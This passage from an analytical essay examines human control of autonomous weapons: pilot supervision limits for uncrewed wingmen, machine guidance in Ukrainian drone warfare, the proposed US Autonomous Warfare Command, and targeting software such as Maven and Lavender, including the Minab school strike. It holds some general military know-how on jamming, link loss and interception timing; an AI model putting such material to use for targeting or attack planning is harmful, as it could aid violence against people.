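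Australia started earlier with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian branch developed and first flew in 2021. In December 2025 Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. This was a fuller test than the American one in July because the target was real. A crewed F/A-18F flew with the MQ-28 and supplied sensor data, but an operator aboard an E-7A, a radar aircraft with a crew of specialists, gave permission to fire. The person making that decision therefore did not have to fly a fighter at the same time.

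### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Cheap wingmen are useful mainly in numbers, so the pilot's attention may become the limit. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), a paper on how people manage several robots:

number of machines = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to give it new instructions. If a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds and each instruction takes 15 seconds, one person can direct five wingmen. In a fight, each wingman may need new instructions after 20 seconds, and the person may need 20 seconds to decide on them, so one person can direct only two.

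The formula assumes that the person has nothing else to do. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, each instruction takes twice as long, and the two results fall to three and one. The formula also assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. If several need a decision at once, some must wait.

Simulator experiments support the idea that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, but the limit varies with the task. Cummings and Guerlain, in *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), had 42 US Navy personnel redirect missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The researchers suggest that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

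That does not mean a fighter pilot could direct 12 wingmen, because the participants sat at a console rather than flying an aircraft, and a missile on its way to a target needs fewer decisions than a wingman in a fight. The 70 per cent threshold is probably more useful than the number of missiles. By that measure, a pilot who already spends half their time on the fighter would have only 20 per cent left for wingmen.

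The kind of supervision also affects performance. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people direct one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The participants flew the drones manually, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. They performed clearly better when approving proposals than with either alternative. This gives some support to a rule that a person must approve every shot, though the study was small and no one directed more than four drones.

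An overloaded pilot could approve targets without properly judging them. Suppose four wingmen each propose a target within the same 30 seconds, and a proper judgment takes 10 seconds. The pilot can judge three and let the fourth target go, or spend 7.5 seconds on each. Under fire, many pilots would probably choose the second option and trust the software more than they should. The Australian arrangement reduces this problem by giving the decision to another crew, but it adds a radio link and a person who sees the fight only through sensors.

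### What a wingman may do when the link fails

An uncrewed wingman receives its orders by radio, unlike the X-29, whose pilot sent commands through wires inside the aircraft, where no enemy could jam them. Distance or terrain can break the radio link, and jamming has routinely broken such links in Ukraine.

An aircraft that loses contact must keep some permissions or it will crash. It has to stay in the air, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow a plan that people set before take-off, such as circling until contact returns or flying home. It could also keep its permission to search, since a mistake in searching is less likely to kill anyone.

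Permission to fire is harder to leave in place when an uncrewed wingman loses contact. If only a human operator can release a weapon, the wingman cannot begin a new attack. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons similarly required that weapons meant to attack only targets chosen by a person not choose new ones after losing contact.

A pilot may approve an attack and then lose the link to the uncrewed wingman before it launches a missile. A minute later, a target flying at 250 metres a second could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its earlier position, and a friendly aircraft might be close to where the target was expected to be. It would therefore be sensible for the approval to expire after a short time, or immediately if the wingman loses track of the target. After launch, it is usually too late to withdraw the approval. The AIM-120 missile switches on its own radar for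 the last part of its flight and then no longer needs the aircraft that fired it.

These limits give an enemy a reason to attack the link, because jamming it would stop the wingman from using its weapons without the enemy having to shoot it down. An air force that loses many fights to jamming will be tempted to give the wingman broader permissions before take-off, such as allowing it to attack anything that flies out of a certain area. That would be advance control, and it would make the wingman an autonomous weapon system for as long as the link was down.

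### Responsibility for acts the pilot cannot follow

A pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen by setting goals will not see most of what they do. Critics object that the pilot may still have to answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a broader version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who did not choose the act, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that it is wrong to fight with weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

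Defenders reply that commanders have always delegated. A general does not follow each soldier's movements, and a flight leader cannot watch everything a human wingman does. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war and ending with the attack. People at each stage make an earlier order more precise or change it as they learn more. Many people therefore shared responsibility before anyone built an uncrewed fighter, and armies have developed ways to assign it.

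The reply works well for flying. The X-29's pilot is still regarded as having been in control even though a computer moved the flaps, and a wingman's choice between a left and a right turn is usually no different. The reply works less well for decisions about whom to attack. A human subordinate can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for a crime. The law of command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, because it holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

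Human wingmen also make different mistakes from one another, so if one tends to misread a certain radar track, another may notice. A fleet of 500 aircraft running the same software could all misread it in the same way, just as one programming error could defeat all three of the X-29's digital channels. However, engineers can test that software in thousands of simulated fights before it flies and examine a complete record afterwards, which a commander cannot do with a human wingman.

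Requiring human approval answers part of Sparrow's objection, because a person has chosen each attack. But the software has already selected and labeled the tracks it reports. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that a system that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force. A pilot who approves a shot because of a wrong label is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado in 2003.

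A fairer division would hold the pilot responsible for the task, the limits and any approval they had the time and information to judge. The people who tested the software, or who assigned one pilot more wingmen than a person can supervise, should be responsible for the rest. This division works only if the pilot knows how the wingmen usually behave. People learn to predict a machine by working with it, and a software update can suddenly make some of what they learned wrong.

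## Drone forces in Ukraine and the American reorganisation of 2026

An uncrewed wingman costs the US Air Force around $30 million. An attack drone at the front in Ukraine can cost as little as $400, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. In 2025 Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion to buy such drones, enough for seven million at $400 each. Each drone carries an explosive charge, and a pilot usually flies it into the target by hand, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Ukrainian and Russian units increasingly let a computer steer for the last few hundred metres. The United States is now reorganising its forces to use cheap uncrewed machines in similar numbers, though its stated reasons have little to do with human reaction time.

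### Why a computer steers at the end of the flight

The pilot's radio link is most likely to fail just before impact. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot and 200 metres from a jammer beside the target, and both transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal at the drone is 625 times as strong as the pilot's, since (5,000 ÷ 200)² = 625.

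The drone also loses its line of sight to the pilot's antenna as it descends. By the horizon formula given earlier for ships' radars, an antenna 4 metres high can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to 49 kilometres away, but it can reach a drone at 1 metre from only 12 kilometres away. Those figures assume flat, bare ground, and a row of trees or houses can cut the link much sooner. A drone that can follow the target with its own camera and computer doesn't need the link for this part of the flight.

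Since 2024 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, and that another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation.

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and some have only 30 per cent. Fedorov wants pilots to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants drones that need no pilot. Moving pilots away from the front protects them, but their signals must then travel farther or pass through relays, which makes the link easier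 to break. Machine guidance shortens training, because marking a vehicle on a screen is easier to learn than flying a drone into it.

Human reaction time matters less when the target is on the ground. Racing pilots react more slowly than computers but still steer drones through gates at high speed, so a good pilot can hit a parked truck. If the pilot's reaction and the video link add a combined delay of 0.3 seconds, a truck crossing the drone's path at 10 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time, and the pilot can aim ahead of it. A computer has a clearer advantage if the truck swerves at the last moment.

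Some units control their drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, instead of by radio. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but jammers cannot block it and the pilot keeps control until impact. Both armies use these drones widely, which suggests that many units needed a better link more than a faster pilot. Russia has far more soldiers to draw on than Ukraine, but its units have also adopted machine guidance, so jamming is probably a stronger reason for both armies to adopt it than a shortage of people.

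### One attack, step by step

The table shows a hypothetical attack on a vehicle 8 kilometres from the pilot. The drone flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 300 metres from the target.

| Step | Who decides or steers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A scout drone films the vehicle | A person judges whether it is hostile | Minutes |
| A unit assigns an attack drone | A commander decides whether to attack and considers who else is nearby | Minutes |
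| The drone flies 7.5 kilometres | The pilot steers | 5 minutes |
| The pilot marks the vehicle on the screen | The pilot confirms the target and hands over the steering | A few seconds |
| The drone flies from 500 to 300 metres | The computer steers, and the pilot can cancel | 8 seconds |
| The drone flies the last 300 metres | The computer steers, and nobody can cancel | 12 seconds |

People make every decision about whom to attack, although software may have pointed out the vehicle. The pilot has 8 seconds to veto the attack, which is enough time to cancel if a bus drives into view beside the target, provided the pilot is still watching. During the last 12 seconds, no one can intervene.

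Nobody can recall a mortar shell after firing it either, but a shell cannot change its target. A tracking program follows a pattern in the image, and it may follow the wrong object if smoke covers the vehicle or another one passes in front. A designer can reduce this danger by making the drone crash or turn away whenever it loses the pattern, though more attacks will then fail.

According to The Cipher Brief, most drone autonomy in Ukraine is limited to guiding the drone at the end of its flight, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions, and the software rarely selects targets independently.

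Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. The figure does not show how many launches it took to destroy those targets, and it comes from one side in the war, so it is weak evidence of how well machine guidance works.

### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with larger drones such as the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that flies at about 50 metres a second. Jet-powered versions are at least twice as fast. Firing an expensive missile at every drone would soon exhaust Ukraine's supply, so Ukraine also sends up small, fast drones to ram the attackers or explode beside them.

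How much time a person has depends on which part of the interception they control. In the example below, radar detects an attacker 15 kilometres from its target site, and the defenders want to destroy it at least 2 kilometres from the site. The interceptor starts from the site and flies at 80 metres a second.

| | Attacker at 50 metres a second | Attacker at 100 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until the attacker is 2 km away | 260 seconds | 130 seconds |
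| Time left to decide, after allowing 25 seconds for the interceptor's flight | 235 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Last 300 metres, approaching from behind | 10 seconds | Impossible: the attacker is faster |
| Last 300 metres, approaching head-on | 2.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Distance closed head-on in 0.2 seconds | 26 metres | 36 metres |

With a single attacker, a person has ample time to approve the launch, but steering the interceptor is harder. A human pilot can chase the slower drone from behind, where small errors matter less. Against the faster one, the interceptor must approach from the front, and the gap between the two aircraft shrinks by 36 metres before the pilot can react. This is the clearest case in the drone war where human reaction time is the main reason for machine guidance.

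A large attack can also involve more drones than the available people can handle in time. If 30 attackers arrive together, hand-flown interceptors need about 30 pilots, because each flight occupies one pilot until it ends. If the interceptors steer themselves and one supervisor needs 10 seconds to approve each launch, the supervisor can approve 23 launches in time against the slower drones, or 10 against the faster ones.

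Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting such a system fire "within fractions of a second" under rules set beforehand. The conclusion is reasonable for mass attacks because the number of attackers makes individual approval impractical. Fractions of a second matter mostly for steering.

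A commander could still approve a whole group of targets at once, such as everything flying towards a city from the east below a certain height. This would be advance control, and it would depend on friendly aircraft staying out of the area. An error would be as dangerous to friendly crews as the Patriot errors of 2003.

### Automatic gun turrets

Small attack drones often come into view close to their targets. Some units now defend vehicles and positions with gun turrets that track a drone and aim automatically. If a turret detects a drone 500 metres away, flying towards it at 30 metres a second, it has 15 seconds to hit the drone before it comes within 50 metres. If the drone first appears over a treeline 150 metres away, the turret has 3.3 seconds.

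The gun must also aim ahead of the drone. A bullet travelling at 800 metres a second takes about 0.19 seconds to cover 150 metres, during which the drone moves almost 6 metres. A computer can calculate this lead and update it many times a second, but a soldier with a rifle has to guess it.

An operator could approve the shot in either case, but 3.3 seconds is too little time to check whether the object is one of the unit's own drones coming back. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the US Army still required a person to authorise fire from the counter-drone turret it tried at Fort Bragg in 2026. That rule protects friendly drones when the turret detects an object far enough away for the operator to check it. At short range, the operator has about as little time to check as a sailor approving a Phalanx shot in the last mile.

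### Robots that hold ground

In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 consecutive days, which officials called a first in modern warfare. Operators controlled them from safe positions, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

These robots were not fast, and people remained in the loop. They replaced infantry because Ukraine was short of soldiers and wanted to stop losing the ones it had. "Robots do not bleed," a commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps said. The 45-day claim comes from the army that held the positions, and how much it proves depends on how hard the Russians tried to take them. Still, the example shows that a force can remove people from the most dangerous places without letting machines decide whom to shoot.

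### Which problems a faster pilot would solve

One way to separate the reasons for autonomy is to imagine a pilot who reacts instantly but is otherwise an ordinary person.

| Problem | Would instant reactions solve it? | A remedy that leaves the steering to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, or losing the signal near the ground | No | A cable or a relay drone |
| The enemy kills the pilots | No | Control from farther away |
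| Too few trained pilots | No | More recruits and better training |
| Many attackers at once | Only in part | More pilots |
| Closing speed in the last seconds | Yes | Approach from behind, if the target is slow enough |

Reaction time is decisive only in the last row, which mainly concerns interceptors and turrets. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A cable limits how far back the pilot can sit, and adding pilots gives the enemy more people to target. Machine guidance is attractive partly because it reduces several of these problems at once.

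### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

The American reorganisation began with purchasing. In a memorandum of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) put one office in charge of developing and buying most uncrewed systems. The office covers small and medium drones, boats, ground robots, swarm software and defences against drones, but not the much larger uncrewed wingmen. It has no authority over how commanders use forces in operations.

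On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate military service. Each existing service will create its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Hegseth assigned a one-year effort to prepare the command, called Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, a former marine and energy trader who directed the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs.

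The project will also test a new way of buying weapons. Engineers and companies are to work directly with military units, change their machines after trials, and sell more of those that succeed. In a letter of 19 October reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that the military would decide which systems to buy in large numbers and which to drop based on competitions, exercises and combat. Commanders in Europe and the Pacific could choose different mixes of systems.

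A one-page memo from the two men, dated 30 November, set the next deadlines, which Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
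| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress controls part of this plan, though accounts differ on how much. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation by law. National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special buying and budget powers may need legislation. In early October, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill included a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, careers and authority to run operational tests, but less power over purchasing. Only the Senate's version had this provision. In case Congress does not approve the plan, the November memo says the secretary "can delegate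 available authorities as necessary".

In October, Hegseth said the Pentagon was requesting roughly $50 billion to help increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026).

### What the official documents mean by speed

The June memorandum justifies the new office on the grounds that America's adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems each year, while the United States has been slow to field them. It calls for machines to be bought and delivered faster, but does not argue that soldiers react too slowly.

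In his speech, Hegseth made a similar complaint, about the acquisition process. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He also wanted large numbers of cheap machines alongside sophisticated weapons, and he saw Ukraine as evidence of the need to adapt quickly.

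Cost is the other main reason. According to the November memo, the command's mission is building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which compares what each side spends to destroy or stop the other's weapons. A defender who fires a $40,000 missile at a $400 drone spends 100 times as much as the attacker. The missile may still be worth firing to save a $5 million vehicle, but the defender cannot keep doing this against an enemy with plenty of drones. West and Strasiser similarly argue, in a letter quoted by The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, that cheap weapons have disrupted an American way of war built on a small number of expensive ones.

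These documents therefore support a claim about production and organisation. They would make sense even if every American drone had a human pilot who could react instantly. Human speed matters indirectly, because a force with millions of machines will not have millions of trained pilots.

### The Army's new units and careers

The day after Hegseth's speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the US Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to put one office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems, Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. These systems include autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, scouts and machines for clearing obstacles, and the army wants them in units by the 2028 fiscal year.

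Under the order, units will also get more 15X tactical drone specialists and more 390A robotics technicians, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army to Establish Futures & Autonomous Systems Command*. Autonomous machines still need many people to prepare, direct and repair them, even if those people no longer steer them.

Each of the army's five corps will test a different use, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*. For example, I Corps will use an artillery battery and a watercraft company, III Corps will use an armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps will use a company for breaching obstacles. In another experiment, Eighth Army helicopter pilots will control the sensors of uncrewed aircraft to find targets beyond the horizon.

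### Machines make first contact

Soldiers often discover an enemy position when somebody in it starts shooting at them. The US Army wants machines to make this first contact instead. Christine Wormuth, then army secretary, announced the goal in October 2023 and said it would leave soldiers to make value-based decisions, accept risk and command (Taylor, 2023, *U.S. Army wants robots, not humans, making first contact*). General James Rainey, who led the army's modernisation, said in Military Times' *The robots are coming* (2024), "We will never again trade blood for first contact."

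The army planned to field its first mixed platoon of people and machines in the 2027 fiscal year to protect troops and reduce their mental and physical burden, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker praised the army's concept for defending NATO's eastern flank, which combines a "largely unmanned tripwire" with missile defences and dispersed weapons for striking back.

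An exercise in Louisiana in April 2026 shows how such an attack might work. The 101st Airborne Division had to break through mines, wire and trenches. Soldiers first launched 25 attack drones, mostly at bunkers, machine guns and wire. Other machines struck jammers and dropped smoke, and two ground robots packed with explosives blew up the remaining mines and obstacles. The riflemen came last, and their brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said every target had been struck before they arrived. He said the attack used 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages, according to News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026). The exercise is better evidence that the sequence is workable than that it would succeed against a real enemy.

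Sending machines ahead gives people more time to decide. If scouting machines travel 3 kilometres in front of a column moving at 15 kilometres an hour, the column learns of an ambush 12 minutes before reaching it. The commander can then stop the column, look at the pictures and choose a response.

The operator of a distant robot under attack can also wait before firing, because only the robot is at risk, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. The delay from requiring human approval is therefore less dangerous with robots, at least until the enemy has destroyed so many that the soldiers behind them are exposed.

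It is less certain whether a small crew can manage so many machines. In an Army Research Laboratory study described by Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and several drones, against human-controlled opponents. Their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This is encouraging, but self-reported workload does not measure how well soldiers judge targets, and a brigade would need far more than two robotic vehicles.

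### Links, supplies and countermeasures

A force that relies on remotely controlled machines can lose much of its strength when the network fails. This is most likely at first contact, because the machines are then closest to enemy jammers and farthest from their operators. Army leaders acknowledged in 2024 that units combining soldiers and machines need a working network protected against cyberattack. Giving the machines broader permission to act on their own would reduce this dependence, but with the same risks as for uncrewed wingmen.

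Cheap machines also need a steady supply of replacements. If each breach used 35 drones, a division that made ten breaches a week would use about 1,500 drones a month on breaching alone. The trucks and people bringing batteries, explosives and spare parts then become targets, as drone crews have in Ukraine.

Many countermeasures cost little. Nets stop small drones, smoke hides vehicles from cameras, and a tracking program may lock onto a painted decoy. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Hegseth as saying, "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars." He believes the system must be able to adapt. Adaptability is a good response to countermeasures, but it fits poorly with a plan to stockpile millions of machines. A drone that has spent three years in a warehouse may face an enemy who learned to defeat it two years earlier. Large stocks make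 more sense if soldiers can replace the radio, camera and software just before use.

### New headquarters before tested doctrine

The US Army is reorganising faster than it can learn from the changes. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that the new army command is a renamed headquarters, the Futures and Concepts Command, which formally began work only in February 2026. The new command will absorb the work of five other organisations while the five corps are still testing what autonomous units should do. The army wants to assess its new breaching machines in early 2027 and field its priority systems by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins on the day the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating.

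West and Strasiser have promised not to "replace one bureaucracy with another", and they say commanders must be able to use the new systems in combat before anyone declares them ready. Waiting for complete doctrine would also have drawbacks, since Ukraine developed much of its own while fighting. But the purchasing office set up in June must field machines quickly while also setting their safety standards, overseeing their testing and deciding when they are ready for mass production. It can halt a system it considers unsafe, though doing so would slow the fielding it was set up to carry out.

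Trials are good at showing whether a drone hits its target and poor at revealing rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a clean record has a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 attacks without a mistake, the error rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a force that carried out a million attacks would make 10,000 mistakes. Exercises would reveal more such mistakes if the organisers put friendly vehicles and civilian cars among the targets.

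## Targeting software and the forecast of war at machine speed

A drone crew usually attacks one target at a time. Armies use targeting software earlier, when they are deciding what to attack, and it can propose targets faster than people can check them. Many of these targets are buildings, which do not move, so a reviewer could spend an hour on one without losing the chance to strike it. But hundreds of other targets may be waiting for review.

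### From sensor data to an approved strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition programs search the pictures and put yellow boxes around possible targets, and an analyst checks the labels. Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

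A person therefore acts at least three times: to confirm the label, to choose the weapon and to order the strike. A large air campaign involves more people. Defense One (2026) describes a "weaponeer" who matches targets with munitions, a lawyer who tells the commander what effects various strikes would have, and planners who turn the list into a war plan and then into orders for each unit.

Much of the time Maven saves is time analysts once spent gathering information. Drew Cukor, a retired marine colonel and the programme's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could study the same targets for the full ten hours, or study 33 times as many targets while spending no more time on each than before.

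Armies have an obvious reason to want more targets or fewer staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The exercises support the claim about speed, but comparing staff numbers cannot show whether 20 people catch as many errors as 2,000.

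### How long a reviewer has for each target

A day has 86,400 seconds. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and one person reviews them all without ever stopping, each target gets 86 seconds. At four words a second, the reviewer could read about 350 words on each target and would have no time left to look at a picture. With more reviewers, the sum is:

time per target = (reviewers on duty × 86,400 seconds) / targets per day

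The last column of the table uses 5,000 targets a day. According to a Washington Post figure cited in a Rudaw opinion article, Maven's processing rate rose to that level from fewer than 100 a day. The claim is about what the software can process, and nobody has shown that people approved that many targets in a day.

| Reviewers on duty | Staff needed for eight-hour shifts | Time each, 1,000 targets a day | Time each, 5,000 targets a day |
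|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 15 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 60 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 300 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |

An army can therefore gain review time by hiring more reviewers, as long as they work in parallel. If a single commander must approve every strike, the first row applies to that commander, however many analysts worked on the list.

Preparation also gives reviewers more time. A reviewer who starts 30 days before the first strike has 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If 900 remote radar sites need 5 minutes each and 100 buildings in towns need 3 hours each, the total is 375 hours, which 16 reviewers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. This works only if the records correctly show which targets are easy to review.

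### The reported twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long people take to review a target comes from the war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a program of that name, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups. One said he would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew about 10 per cent of the program's results were errors.

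One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each would take 4,625 shifts. If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking that a target was male would not have cleared any of the men among them.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF did not say in its reply how long analysts spend on each target.

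Other evidence casts doubt on part of the denial. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool starts with people the army already suspects, looks for characteristics they share, and scores other people by how closely they match. A book by the unit's commander suggests membership of a chat group or frequent changes of phone as possible signs, though civilians in a war also change phones. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a closely related system.

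Officers reportedly set the score above which a person could become a target. This is a form of advance control, and it also determines the reviewers' workload. Lowering the threshold puts more names on the list and usually raises the share of errors, so reviewers need more time for each name but have less.

A second program, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted on the AI Incident Database. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel used such tools more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

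The claim that software helped produce targets quickly is therefore well supported. The twenty-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's account of his own practice. That account and the army's directives could both be genuine, since soldiers do not always follow written rules. But Abraham's sources also said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without thorough checks, which the military's reply contradicts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out both sides and quotes two scholars, Renic and Schwarz, who think such systems, as described, exist to produce more targets rather than to choose them more carefully.

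### The strikes on Iran

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026 and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. At that average of about 342 a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have just over four minutes for each target.

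These figures are strike counts and don't measure how many people reviewed the targets or for how long. Planners could also have checked many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. The 86 seconds and Gaza's twenty seconds are therefore poor evidence of how Central Command reviewed its targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that software had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A Central Command spokesman quoted in Jewish World Review's *war games* said the software screened incoming data first so that analysts could concentrate on verification. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics raised doubts that verification had kept up, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may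 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have.

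The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, who agree that the intelligence was out of date. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but stored the note in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

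Officials' accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. In September, Bloomberg's sources said investigators had found an over-reliance on artificial intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence and had used it to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, which had lost staff to cuts, did not review the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

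In July, however, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, at least one program displayed the warnings its users needed, and people overrode them. The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are compatible if the warnings came from a different program, or if only some staff saw them.

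No published evidence shows that software chose to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out. In March, Defense One took the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Later reports make that more plausible, but the wrong database entry was years old, so people had ample time to correct it before the war. The haste of the final weeks removed one of the last chances to notice it. Triage would not have protected the school either, because a site listed as a military compound would probably have been among the easy cases.

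### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

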